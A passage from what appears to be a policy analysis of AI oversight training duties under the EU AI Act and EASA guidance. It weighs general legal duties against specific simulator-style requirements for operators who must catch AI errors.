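| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | In effect, yes, because overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations | Not expressly, though overseers must be able to detect anomalies | No test is specified |
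| EASA's questions for applicants | In effect, yes, because they concern the human role in a particular system | They cover abnormal operations but name no exercises | They ask for evidence about the system, not about the training |

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave out the details. The AI Act covers systems as different as a grid assistant and a mammogram reader, and no syllabus could suit both. A fixed list of exercises would also go out of date with software updates, and could become a routine test like Patriot's certificate.

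But a general duty is easy to meet on paper. Suppose an inspector visits two grid companies. One gave its operators an hour's lecture on AI, and the other had them practise rejecting wrong switching plans in a simulator. Both have attendance records. The inspector could argue that the lecture was not the "necessary" training under Article 26, but would have no agreed standard to support the argument.

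Regulators have set more specific training requirements before. Airline pilots must practise handling engine failures, and 737 MAX pilots must train in a simulator. But these rules concerned classic automation and known faults, and regulators imposed the MAX requirement only after two crashes had shown which fault pilots needed to practise.

A rule could also specify the result and leave the method to the employer. For example, a grid company might have to show that its operators catch most of the errors the developer has documented, in scenarios they have not seen before. This would avoid a fixed syllabus and give inspectors something to check. Small employers would need to pool their results, perhaps through developers who run the tests across several customers. The rule would cover only known errors. However, the EU has moved in the opposite direction with Article 4, shifting the focus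 from the level of literacy staff reach to the measures their employer takes.
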